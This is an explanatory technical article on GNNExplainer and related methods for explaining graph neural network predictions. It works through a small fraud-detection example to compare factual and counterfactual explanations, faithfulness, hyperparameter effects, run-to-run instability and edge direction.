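# Explaining graph neural network predictions with GNNExplainer and related methods, and whether the explanations help analysts

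## What a graph neural network computes and what an explanation can claim

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about things (nodes) joined by relations (edges), such as accounts joined by payments, computers joined by network connections, or atoms joined by chemical bonds. Its output is a label or a probability, with no reasons attached. An explainer is a method that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns the inputs that mattered for that prediction, usually as a small set of nodes and edges called an explanation subgraph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented the first general method of this kind, and many others have followed.

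GNNs are used in fraud detection. In *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe a model that scores users of the Chinese payment service Weixin Pay for credit fraud. Its graph has billions of nodes and edges and links each user to risk events, such as an adverse credit record. Researchers at the US bank Capital One compared GNNs with the bank's production model for detecting account takeovers, which uses a table of features for each session. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that most of the improvement came from putting the data in graph form and from past fraud labels, delayed as they would be in live use. More elaborate network designs added little. An explanation that listed only a session's own features would therefore omit much of what made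 the GNN better.

### Message passing and the computation graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. Each node has a list of numbers called features. For an account, these might be its age, balance and number of payments last week. A GNN processes the features in layers, and each layer takes three steps, which Ying and colleagues call MSG, AGG and UPDATE. First, the layer computes a message for each pair of joined nodes from both nodes' current numbers and the kind of relation between them. It then aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, for instance by adding them up. Last, it updates each node by combining the aggregated message with the node's previous numbers and applying a non-linear function. This scheme is called message passing, and *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit it.

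The textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives the most basic version as

new h(u) = σ( W_self · h(u) + W_neigh · Σ h(v) + b ),

where h(u) is the current list of numbers at node u, the sum runs over u's neighbours v, σ is the non-linear function, and training sets the weights W_self and W_neigh and the constant b.

The choice of aggregation affects what an explanation means. According to the chapter, a sum can become unstable when one node has a hundred times as many neighbours as another. The usual remedy is to take an average, which loses information about the number of neighbours. Deleting a payment from a sum removes one term and leaves the others unchanged, but deleting one from an average also gives more weight to every remaining payment, so removing a harmless one can raise an account's score.

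After one layer of a graph neural network, a node's numbers depend on its immediate neighbours. After two, they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours, because the first layer has already mixed that information into the neighbours' numbers. A model with L layers therefore cannot use information from more than L steps away. The part of the graph within that distance is called the computation graph. Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that it fully determines the prediction, so an explainer does not need to examine the rest of the graph. The computation graph can still be large. If every account received payments from 20 others, with no overlap, a prediction about one account would depend on 420 others in a two-layer model and 8,420 in a three-layer model. The L-step limit does not hold for some recent designs, such as graph transformers, in which distant nodes can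 exchange information directly. *GNN Explainers 2.0* (Khan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) lists graph transformers among the models that need a different kind of explanation method.

### One alert and the person who reviews it

Financial institutions rarely use a single threshold to turn a model's score into a decision, according to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). They commonly automate the clear cases and send the rest to people. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at a large online merchant, whose model is a random forest (a set of decision trees), not a GNN. The model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves transactions that score under 500, which make up 82.1 per cent of the total, and automatically declines the top 3.2 per cent, which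 score above 617. Fraud analysts review the rest. They see the score, the addresses, the items, the buyer's location and device, and the card's history, and then allow the transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

If the analyst allows a fraud, the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If the analyst rejects an honest customer, the merchant may lose the sale and the customer's future business. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but the senior analyst may have to do more research or contact the customer, which takes far longer. When the alert is on an account instead of a purchase, the analyst can likewise clear, block or escalate it.

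The score mainly determines which cases reach the analyst. Every case in the merchant's review band has a middling score, more or less by construction, and an analyst can't investigate the difference between 540 and 560. Two accounts can also have the same score for unrelated reasons. An analyst who knows which payments contributed to the score can check who sent them, whether other victims have complained about that sender, and whether the money was simply wages. Many explainers also fail to provide this kind of lead. Khan and colleagues criticise them for returning numerical feature scores when a financial analyst or a doctor needs structures that are meaningful in their field.

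### A worked example

Account T has received payments from three accounts, A, B and C. The model gives these senders risk values of 2, 2 and 0.5 and computes

p = sigmoid(−3 + sum of the values),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the predicted probability that T is fraudulent, and the system flags T when p exceeds 0.5. This is the basic GNN above with one layer and one number per node. The message is the sender's risk value and the aggregation is a sum. The update adds −3, gives T's own features no weight, and applies the sigmoid. All three payments together give p = 0.818, so the system raises an alert on T.

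Three payments allow only eight possible subsets, few enough to compute the model's output for each.

| Payments kept | Sum of risk values | p | Flag on T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.047 | no |
| A | 2 | 0.269 | no |
| B | 2 | 0.269 | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.076 | no |
| A and B | 4 | 0.731 | yes |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.378 | no |
| B and C | 2.5 | 0.378 | no |
| A, B and C | 4.5 | 0.818 | yes |

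Such a table would be too large to write out for real graphs. Even twenty edges have more than a million subsets, so explainers search or approximate.

A factual explanation is a part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the prediction. A and B together qualify, since p stays at 0.731 without C. The full set of three also qualifies, which shows a weakness in the definition. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* that the whole graph always reproduces its own prediction and explains nothing. A factual explainer must therefore favor small explanations, and the smallest one for T is A and B.

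A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the input that reverses the prediction. Removing the payment from A lowers p to 0.378 and clears the flag. Removing the payment from B has the same effect, but removing the one from C leaves p at 0.731 and the flag in place. T therefore has two counterfactual explanations of one payment each. Neither is a factual explanation, because the payment from A or B alone gives a p of only 0.269. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) defines a counterfactual as a minimal change to features and structure, so the change need not be a deletion. Lowering A's risk value from 2 to 0.5 would also clear the flag, because p would fall to 0.5 and the flag requires p to be above 0.5.

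Tan and colleagues call the two ideas sufficiency and necessity. A set of edges is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction given only that set, and necessary if the model makes a different prediction when that set is removed. In their example, a GNN classes a molecule as mutagenic, and chemists know that a nitrobenzene structure is the cause. Factual reasoning, which looks for a sufficient set, returned that structure along with surplus edges from other carbon rings. Counterfactual reasoning, which looks for a necessary set, returned three edges, which were enough to break the structure but did not cover all of it. Their method looks for a small set that passes both tests. For T, that set is again A and B. The value of p is 0.731 when only the pair remains and 0.076 when only the pair is missing.

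The two tests disagree more sharply when the evidence is redundant. If two more accounts, D and E, also pay T, each with a risk value of 2, A and B are still sufficient. But if A and B are removed, the values of C, D and E add up to 4.5, so p is 0.818, the same as in the original graph. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most methods that explain single predictions return subgraphs whose removal does not necessarily change the result. The paper attributes this to the non-convexity of GNNs, but repetition in the data is enough to cause it.

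An analyst can use both kinds of answer. The factual one gives the evidence that supports the flag. The counterfactual one identifies a payment the flag depends on. If that payment proved innocent, the flag would be removed, so the analyst has reason to investigate A or B before C.

### Who explains, and how much

Most GNN explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they compute an explanation after the model is trained and leave the model unchanged. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts these with self-interpretable models, which contain a component that extracts a subgraph that also serves as the explanation. According to the survey, building explanations into a model often makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

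In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even a built-in explanation must be tested to see whether it is true to the model. Their essay is about language models, but the point applies equally to GNNs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a formal reason for this caution. It proves that, on some tasks, a minimal subgraph that distinguishes the class can have zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to include every cause of the prediction. In the graph with D and E, for example, A and B are a minimal explanation, but a reader who saw only that explanation would not learn that D and E had the same influence.

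Explanations also differ in scope. The ones for T concern a single case, while a class-level explanation describes a general pattern in the model's predictions, for example that it flags accounts with at least two high-risk senders. Ying and colleagues obtain something like this by aligning the explanations of many nodes in one class and merging them into a prototype. Other methods generate a typical pattern from scratch. A generated pattern may not occur in T's case, which makes it a poor guide for an analyst deciding about T, though it could help a team that audits the model. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes most existing explainers as factual, post-hoc and concerned with one instance at a time.

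### Faithful, plausible, useful

People judge explanations by three standards and often confuse them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with a known answer or with expert judgement. Usefulness is whether people who see the explanation make better decisions than people who do not.

A faithful explanation can look implausible to an analyst and lead to a wrong decision. Suppose that A is the employer of T's owner, B is the tax office, and the model has wrongly learned to give both a high risk value. C is an account that investigators have tied to a fraud ring. An explainer that returns A and B is faithful, because the payments involving A and B keep the flag in place and C does not. The explanation looks absurd to the analyst, who takes the alert for a false alarm and clears T. If T belongs to the ring, that decision is wrong.

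Suppose a different explainer returns C. The analyst finds this explanation plausible and blocks T, but it is unfaithful, because C alone gives a probability of 0.076 and the model would still flag T without C. If T's owner is honest and only sold a bicycle to someone in the ring, the analyst has blocked an innocent account for a reason that contributed almost nothing to the model's output. If the truth about T were reversed in each story, both decisions would be right, even though the model and the explanations would be the same.

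Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explainer for a text classifier that would consistently help users even though its explanations are false. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, which would improve their decisions. An explanation can also pass the first two standards and fail the third. If A and B were notorious fraud accounts, naming them would be faithful and plausible, but an analyst who already had T's payment history on the screen would probably have blocked T anyway.

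Researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that these can deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale when it does not. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning.

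Because the standards differ, each needs its own test. Expert approval cannot establish faithfulness, since an expert who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Researchers cannot read the model's inner process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For GNNs, the usual proxies are fidelity scores, which measure how the prediction changes when the explanation subgraph is removed or is the only part kept. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

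Testing whether explanations are useful takes an experiment with people, and the choice of people and task matters a good deal. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue for testing analysts as they do their real job on real data, with a comparison group that sees the model's score but no explanation. Without that group, any benefit of the score would be credited to the explanation. They also cite evidence against two easier substitutes for such an experiment. Neither people's ability to guess a model's output from its explanations nor their opinion of the explanations' quality predicted how well they performed an actual task with those explanations.

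## Running GNNExplainer on one prediction

GNNExplainer gives every edge in the computation graph an adjustable weight, then optimises the weights step by step so that the model keeps its prediction while relying on as few edges as possible. Ying and colleagues designed it for any GNN that uses message passing.

### The objective

The method starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It looks for the subgraph that maximises

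I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where I(Y; S) is the mutual information, Y is the label and S is a candidate explanation subgraph with the features of its nodes. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure of one label and highest when all labels are equally likely. The model is already trained, so H(Y) is constant and only the second term, the conditional entropy, depends on the subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy. A size limit, K_M, stops the search from returning the whole computation graph.

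Minimising entropy does not always make the prediction as probable as possible, although Ying and colleagues treat the two as the same. Entropy measures the model's confidence, regardless of which label it predicts. For account T, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.475 when the model is given all three payments, 0.582 when it is given A and B, and 0.191 when it is given none. Without any payments the model predicts with near certainty that T is honest, so a search that minimised entropy alone would explain a fraud flag with an empty graph. In practice GNNExplainer avoids this problem by minimising a different loss, in which the label is fixed in advance.

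### From whole subgraphs to fractional edges

A computation graph usually has too many subsets of edges to try them all, so GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number between 0 and 1. It can then adjust all the numbers by gradient descent on the loss.

Ying and colleagues justify this in two steps. They first treat the explanation as a random subgraph that includes each edge independently, with its own probability, and aim to minimise the average conditional entropy over such subgraphs. Computing that average would require running the model on very many subgraphs, so they instead run it once on an averaged graph in which each edge has a strength equal to its probability. This second step relies on Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function's values to its value at the average input, and requires the function to be convex (bowl-shaped). Neural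 networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the step by reporting that, with suitable penalties, the optimisation often found good explanations in their experiments anyway.

Independent edge probabilities also cannot represent cases where edges matter only in combination. For example, a payment that completes a loop of transfers may be important only if the rest of the loop is present.

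### The loss and one step on account T

The quantity that GNNExplainer minimises is the cross-entropy loss

−log P(Y = y | G = A_c ⊙ σ(M), X = X_c).

G is the graph and X the node features that the model receives. A_c records the edges in the computation graph, and X_c holds the features of its nodes. M contains one adjustable parameter for each edge, and each parameter can be any number. The sigmoid σ converts these parameters to values between 0 and 1, which form the edge mask, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the label y using the masked graph.

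The user can set y to the model's own prediction, to learn why the model made it, or to the true label, to learn which parts of the graph support the right answer. PyTorch Geometric's *explain.rst*, a tutorial for a widely used GNN software library, calls these explanations of the "model" and of the "phenomenon". If T's owner is honest, using the true label pushes all three masks down, since every payment raises the risk, and leaves the explanation empty. An analyst who wants to know why the alert fired needs y set to the model's prediction.

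This loss alone favours keeping every edge that helps the prediction at all, so GNNExplainer adds two penalties. The size penalty is proportional to the sum of the mask values. The entropy penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, because it is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at either end.

Suppose all three mask values for T start at 0.5. The model then receives half of each payment's risk value, or 2.25 in total, so p = sigmoid(−0.75) = 0.321 and the prediction loss is −ln 0.321 = 1.137. The gradient for each parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The prediction loss contributes −(1 − p) × (risk value) × m(1 − m) to this gradient, where m is the mask value, and a size penalty of 0.5 per edge adds 0.5 × m(1 − m). The entropy penalty adds nothing yet because its slope is zero at 0.5.

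| Edge | Risk value | Gradient from the prediction | Gradient from the size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.340 | +0.125 | −0.215 |
| B | 2 | −0.340 | +0.125 | −0.215 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.085 | +0.125 | +0.040 |

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, so the parameters for A and B rise and the one for C falls. With a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient) of 1, the mask values become 0.553 for A and B and 0.490 for C. The probability rises to 0.368 and the prediction loss drops to 1.000.

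Later steps continue in the same direction. Raising C's mask always adds more to the size penalty than it takes off the prediction loss. Raising A's or B's mask lowers the total as long as p is below 0.75, and p is 0.731 when both are fully present and C is gone. The masks for A, B and C therefore move toward 1, 1 and 0. Comparing whole subsets gives the same answer. Prediction loss plus size penalty is 1.313 for A and B, 1.701 for all three payments, 1.813 for A alone and 3.049 for none.

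In T, the loss on the averaged graph understates the average loss over real subgraphs. The loss on the half-strength graph is 1.137, but if each payment were instead present or absent with equal chance, the average loss over the eight real subsets would be 1.340. Ying and colleagues describe the averaged version as an upper bound, but T's model is simple enough for the prediction loss to be convex, and Jensen's inequality makes the averaged version a lower bound for a convex function. A low loss on fractional edges therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on the subgraph that the analyst finally sees. The training data also contained no half-strength payments.

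The last stage turns the mask into a subgraph. The 2019 implementation uses the highest threshold that keeps at least K_M edges, including all edges tied at the threshold, and then keeps only the connected piece that contains the explained node. For T, setting K_M to one would therefore still return both A and B, and setting it to three would add C, whatever its mask value.

### Masking node features

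GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask, which has one value per feature and applies to all nodes in the explanation. The simplest version multiplies each feature by its mask value, so an excluded feature becomes zero. This fails when zero is informative. Suppose a model flags accounts partly because they are new, and an account opened today has an age of 0 days. Setting its age to zero leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so age looks irrelevant even though it contributed to the flag.

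To avoid this, Ying and colleagues replace excluded features with values drawn from the data. They compute

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F,

where X_S holds the real features of the nodes in the explanation, F is the feature mask and Z is a random sample of feature values from those nodes. When F is 1 the formula returns the real value, and when F is 0 it returns the sampled one. The new account might then receive an age of 900 days, its fraud probability would fall, and the mask would register that age mattered. Writing the replacement this way also lets the gradient pass through to F, so the method can learn both masks together. A second limit, K_F, caps the number of features in the explanation.

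Some software leaves this step out. The code in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* multiplies the features by the mask and draws no samples, so it shrinks excluded features towards zero. If zero is a meaningful value for a feature, such as the number of earlier complaints or days since the last login, this version can give the misleading result that the original design was meant to prevent. Centring the features first, so that zero means "average", reduces the problem.

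Mask scores are also always positive, so they do not show whether a feature or an edge raises or lowers the prediction, as Hieu (2023) points out in a dissertation on payment fraud, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*. An analyst who sees a high score for account age cannot tell from it whether the account was suspiciously new or old. For edges, the ambiguity is mostly in the low scores. If T had also received a salary from a trusted employer, with a risk value of −1, the optimisation would push that payment's mask down, just as it does for an irrelevant payment. The explanation would then omit the salary, which an analyst deciding whether to clear T would want to know about.

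### Links, whole graphs and classes

GNNExplainer uses the same optimisation to explain predictions about links and whole graphs. For a predicted link between two accounts, it learns a mask for each account. For a whole-graph label, such as one for a molecule, it uses the computation graphs of all the nodes together. Explanations for single nodes tend to be connected, because the size penalty removes edges that cannot pass a message to the node and so have no effect on the prediction. Explanations for whole graphs can be in several pieces, and the user can keep the largest if the answer should be one structure, such as a chemical group.

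To build a prototype for a class, GNNExplainer picks as a reference the node whose internal representation is closest to the class average. It then matches the other nodes' explanations to the reference node's and takes the median of the matched graphs, so that a few odd cases have little influence. Ying and colleagues tried this on sets of ten explanations. They describe the matching as the hard part, because no fast method is known for finding the largest structure that several graphs share, and they call for more research on it.

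### The 2019 experiments

The original tests used artificial graphs for which the correct explanations were known. The researchers built a base graph, attached copies of a small pattern (a motif) to it, and trained a GNN to predict each node's role in the pattern. A good explanation of the prediction for a node in a motif should then consist of that motif's edges.

BA-Shapes has a base graph of 300 nodes, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, and 80 five-node motifs shaped like a house. Its four node classes are the top, middle and bottom of a house and everything else. BA-Community joins two such graphs, which gives eight classes, and adds node features. The other two datasets start from an eight-level binary tree. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to the tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids. The GNNs were at least 95 per cent accurate on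 these tasks.

GNNExplainer was compared with two baselines. The gradient baseline scores an edge by how much the GNN's loss changes when the edge is changed slightly. The attention baseline uses a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and takes those weights as importance scores. Because the other GNNs have no attention weights, this baseline explains a separately trained model. Explanation accuracy measures how well each method's scores identify the motif's edges.

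| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.612 |

Ying and colleagues summarise these results as a relative gain of 17.1 per cent on average and up to 43.0 per cent. The larger figure comes from Tree-Grid, where GNNExplainer scored 0.875 and attention scored 0.612. Against the stronger gradient baseline, the gain is 31 per cent on Tree-Grid and a fairly modest 5 to 11 per cent on the other three datasets.

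The researchers also set K_M to the size of the true explanation on these four datasets. An analyst investigating a real alert wouldn't know how many payments the right explanation contains. This choice probably had little effect on the accuracy score, which depends on the edge weights, but it made the displayed subgraphs look cleaner than an ordinary user could expect. Planted motifs are also a flawed test because a trained GNN may not rely on the motif at all.

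Two real datasets had no known correct explanations, so the paper evaluates the results by eye, with K_M set to 10. One contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the NH2 and NO2 groups, which chemists know to be mutagenic. The other contains 2,000 Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. In question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which is consistent with a few experts answering many questions. In ordinary discussions, they showed tree-like shapes. These examples show that the explanations were plausible, but provide little evidence about whether the GNNs relied on those structures.

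### Settings that change the answer

A GNNExplainer user has to choose a size limit, penalty weights, a number of steps and a threshold. Software libraries supply different defaults. DIG, a library for research on graph learning, sets the edge-entropy penalty weight to 0.001, while PyTorch Geometric sets it to 1.0.

| Setting | 2019 paper | PyTorch Geometric | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
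| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Edge-size penalty | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Feature-size penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The size penalty matters most for T. Below about 0.11 per edge, keeping all three payments (A, B and C) gives the lowest total loss. The usual default of 0.005 is in this range. Between 0.11 and 1, the best subset is A and B. Between 1 and about 1.7, it is a single payment, which would not trigger the flag by itself. Above that, keeping no payments gives the lowest loss.

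On a busier account, the same default can remove every payment from the explanation. Suppose that T's total risk of 4.5 came from 1,000 payments of 0.0045 each. At the start, the prediction term would push each payment's mask up with a strength of about 0.003, while the penalty would push it down with a strength of 0.005, so every mask would fall. The PyTorch Geometric reference page *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer* advises users to adjust the penalty to the average number of edges per node. A fraud team whose accounts range from three payments to thousands may need more than one penalty value.

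The number of steps limits how far the masks can move. The 2019 paper and PyTorch Geometric both use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size. With PyTorch Geometric's defaults, 100 steps of 0.01 can move a parameter by about 1, enough to take a mask value from 0.5 to about 0.73. The 2019 settings allow 300 steps of 0.001, which reach only about 0.57. Many mask values will therefore finish well short of 0 or 1, so what the explanation includes will depend on where the threshold is set.

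For T, all three gradients point upwards at the default penalty, and Adam raises C about as fast as A and B. If the masks start at equal values, they all finish a little above 0.7, and no threshold reliably separates C from the payments that matter. With a penalty of 0.5, C's gradient points downwards, so C drops below 0.3 while A and B climb to about 0.7, and any threshold near 0.5 gives the right pair. A user can detect the first problem by checking the mask values before applying a threshold. A clear gap suggests where to set the threshold, but if similar values run together without a gap, any threshold is arbitrary. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, lists the arbitrary threshold among GNNExplainer's main limitations.

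The size limit determines how much the analyst has to read and how much of the evidence the explanation keeps. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), GNNExplainer's fidelity on molecules ranged from 0.218 to 0.322 across four size limits, so a comparison between two explainers means little unless both use the same limit. A limit that is too small splits up evidence that matters only in combination. With a limit of one, for example, T's explanation would keep A and drop B if A's mask value ended slightly above B's. A large limit lets in payments like C, which an investigator may then spend time checking.

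GNNExplainer also repeats the whole optimisation for every prediction. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* describes this as too computationally demanding for very large biomedical graphs. The computation graphs in the 2019 experiments had fewer than 100 nodes, and a hundred or so runs of the model on a graph of that size take little time. A team that explains only the alerts its analysts open usually has enough computing capacity for this, but explaining every transaction that passes through a payment system would require far more.

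### Variation between runs

Running GNNExplainer twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review of databases and methods, calls this a key issue with the method. The masks start from random values, and because the loss is non-convex, different starting values can lead to different results.

PyTorch Geometric draws the starting parameters with a standard deviation of √(2/N), where N is the number of nodes in the graph. For T and its three senders that is 0.71, so mask values commonly start between about 0.33 and 0.67. If A started at 0.33 and C at 0.67, the default settings would leave A near 0.57 and C near 0.84, and the explanation would rank C, the least important payment, above A, one of the two that caused the flag. The standard deviation shrinks as the graph grows. With 1,000 nodes it is 0.045, enough to change the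 order of near-equal edges but not to hide a large difference. Small graphs therefore need more care, including those made by cutting out an account's neighbourhood before running the explainer.

Some variation between runs comes from redundant evidence in the graph. In the version of T's graph with two extra senders, D and E, four payments have the same risk value, and any two of them are enough to trigger the flag. When the explanation is limited to two edges, the random start determines which two are returned. One run might return A and B, and the next B and D. Both explanations are correct but incomplete. An analyst who saw several runs would learn that the flag does not depend on any particular pair, which a single run would not show.

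*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tested the method's stability on problems where network theory suggests what should matter. In the simplest, GNNs had to distinguish two kinds of random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number of them. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new links are more likely to go to nodes that already have many, which produces a few large hubs. Each node had four features: its number of links (degree), its neighbours' average degree, how densely its neighbours are linked to one another (clustering), and its core number, which is high for nodes in tightly connected parts of the graph. The researchers trained three types of GNN with one to four layers, and all classified every graph correctly.

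Since the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees, the researchers expected degree to be the most important feature, but GNNExplainer's feature masks often gave as much or more weight to the neighbours' average degree and the core number. The ranking also changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the size of the internal representation and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Only the low importance of clustering stayed much the same. The ranking varied even more on a harder task, telling apart randomised versions of four real networks, where the models again had perfect accuracy.

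The instability is stronger evidence against the method than the disagreement with theory. Theory describes how the graphs were made, but a GNN can use any feature that differs between them. For example, if each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, practically every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size. A GNN could separate the two kinds by core number alone, and a mask that identified core number as the important feature would then be faithful.

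The experiment also doesn't show what causes the instability. A different seed can change both the model and the explanation, and Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov note that either could be responsible. *GRAFT* (2026), which tests another explainer, suggests that the models account for part of it. Across GNNs retrained from different random starts, the overlap between the selected features ranged from 0.11 to 1.00 (identical selections), depending on the dataset and type of GNN. The random-graph study measured feature masks on graphs with no special subgraph to find, so its results may not carry over to the edge masks that a fraud analyst would see.

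A fraud team can separate the two causes by rerunning the explainer on the same trained model. Any variation that remains is the kind that matters for a single alert, because the model does not change while the analyst is working on it. Retraining can add variation that matters when the team compares this month's explanations with last month's, or tells a regulator which features its system relies on.

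### Edge direction

Many GNN pipelines discard the direction of payments. Some common GNN designs, including the standard graph convolutional network, use mathematics that is simplest when every edge runs both ways, so developers add a reverse edge for each real one. The model then cannot distinguish an account that sent money to T from one that received money from T. If stolen funds moved from account A to T and then to account F, an explanation that highlights both edges would show an analyst that the three accounts are connected, but not where the money started or ended.

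Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, compared this approach with preprocessing that preserves direction. They built artificial graphs, called DiLink, by joining two base graphs with one-way or two-way links, so that the correct answer depends partly on direction. They scored explanations by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true explanation ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. Preserving direction raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 on DiLink-Motif and from 0.777 to 0.905 on DiLink-Base. On the older datasets, which have no meaningful direction, AUC changed little, from 0.925 to 0.926 on BA-Shapes and from 0.948 to 0.937 on Tree-Cycles.

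The paper also proves that the best explanation in a directed graph carries at least as much information about the label as the best one in its two-way version, because the two-way graph can be computed from the directed one but not the reverse. The proof covers only the best possible explanation, which GNNExplainer may not find in either graph. The preprocessing happens before training, so it changes the model as well as the explanation, and some of the measured improvement may come from a GNN that learned the task better.

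Sun and colleagues also report better fidelity on citation networks and Amazon product graphs, but these results are harder to interpret. Their printed formula for one score measures how far the probability falls when the explanation is removed, and they count a smaller fall as better. An explanation that hardly affected the prediction would therefore score well. They cite money laundering as a motivation but tested no payment data, so the size of the effect in a real fraud system is unknown.

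An explainer cannot recover the direction of an edge if the GNN never received it. For a model that uses direction, PyTorch Geometric learns a separate mask value for each directed edge, so a payment from A to T and a refund from T to A can have different scores. When a relation has no direction, such as two accounts sharing a device, PyTorch Geometric stores it as two directed edges, and the explanation may keep one and drop the other. DIG has an option that gives both edges the same weight, which suits shared devices but not payments.

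## Training one explainer for all predictions, or a model that explains itself

GNNExplainer took about seven seconds to explain one flagged account in an industrial fraud system, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *SEFraud*. At that rate, a team with 500 alerts a day could explain them all in just under an hour, which is manageable, but explaining all of the roughly 86,000 accounts in one month of their bank data would take almost a week.

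Two approaches avoid repeating the optimisation for every prediction. One is to train a separate explainer once, on many predictions, and then apply it to new ones, as PGExplainer does. The other is to build the explainer into the model, as GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention) does, so that every prediction comes with an explanation.

### How PGExplainer works

GNNExplainer adjusts a separate number for each edge. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which instead trains one small neural network that can score any edge and leaves the GNN unchanged.

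To explain the prediction for node v, PGExplainer runs the GNN and takes the list of numbers that the last layer produces for each node, known as the node's embedding. For every edge in the computation graph, the small network then computes a score from three embeddings:

ω(i, j) = MLP[ z(i), z(j), z(v) ],

where z(i) and z(j) are the embeddings of the edge's two ends, z(v) is the embedding of the explained node, and MLP is the small network. Including z(v) allows the same payment to matter for one account and not for another. The sigmoid of ω is the probability of keeping the edge.

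To train the network, PGExplainer has to try out random subgraphs, but a yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient. It therefore draws a fractional strength for each edge:

e = σ( ( log u − log(1 − u) + ω ) / τ ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the payment from A has a score of 2, which means a keeping probability of 0.88, and the draw gives u = 0.3. The payment's strength is then 0.56 at a temperature of 5, 0.64 at a temperature of 2, and practically 1 at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures produce nearly whole edges but make training harder. Luo and colleagues lower the temperature only from 5 to 2, so the GNN still receives many half-strength edges at the end of training, much as it does under GNNExplainer.

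The GNN then makes a prediction from each sampled graph, and training minimises

−Σ_i Σ_k Σ_c P(c | G_i) log P(c | Ĝ_ik),

where i runs over the training instances, k over the sampled graphs for each instance and c over the classes. G_i is the original graph and Ĝ_ik a sampled one. Luo and colleagues add size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer, with weights of 0.05 and 1.0, and go through the training instances 30 times.

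This loss is lowest when the sampled graph reproduces the model's original probabilities, whereas GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the flagged label becomes more certain. The difference affects how the methods treat evidence that an account is innocent. If account T also received a salary with a risk value of −1, the model would give p = 0.622. Leaving out only the salary would raise p to 0.818 and the loss from 0.663 to 0.768. PGExplainer's loss therefore favours keeping the salary, but only weakly, because leaving out both the salary and the payment from C gives a loss of 0.691, and the size penalty favours the smaller set.

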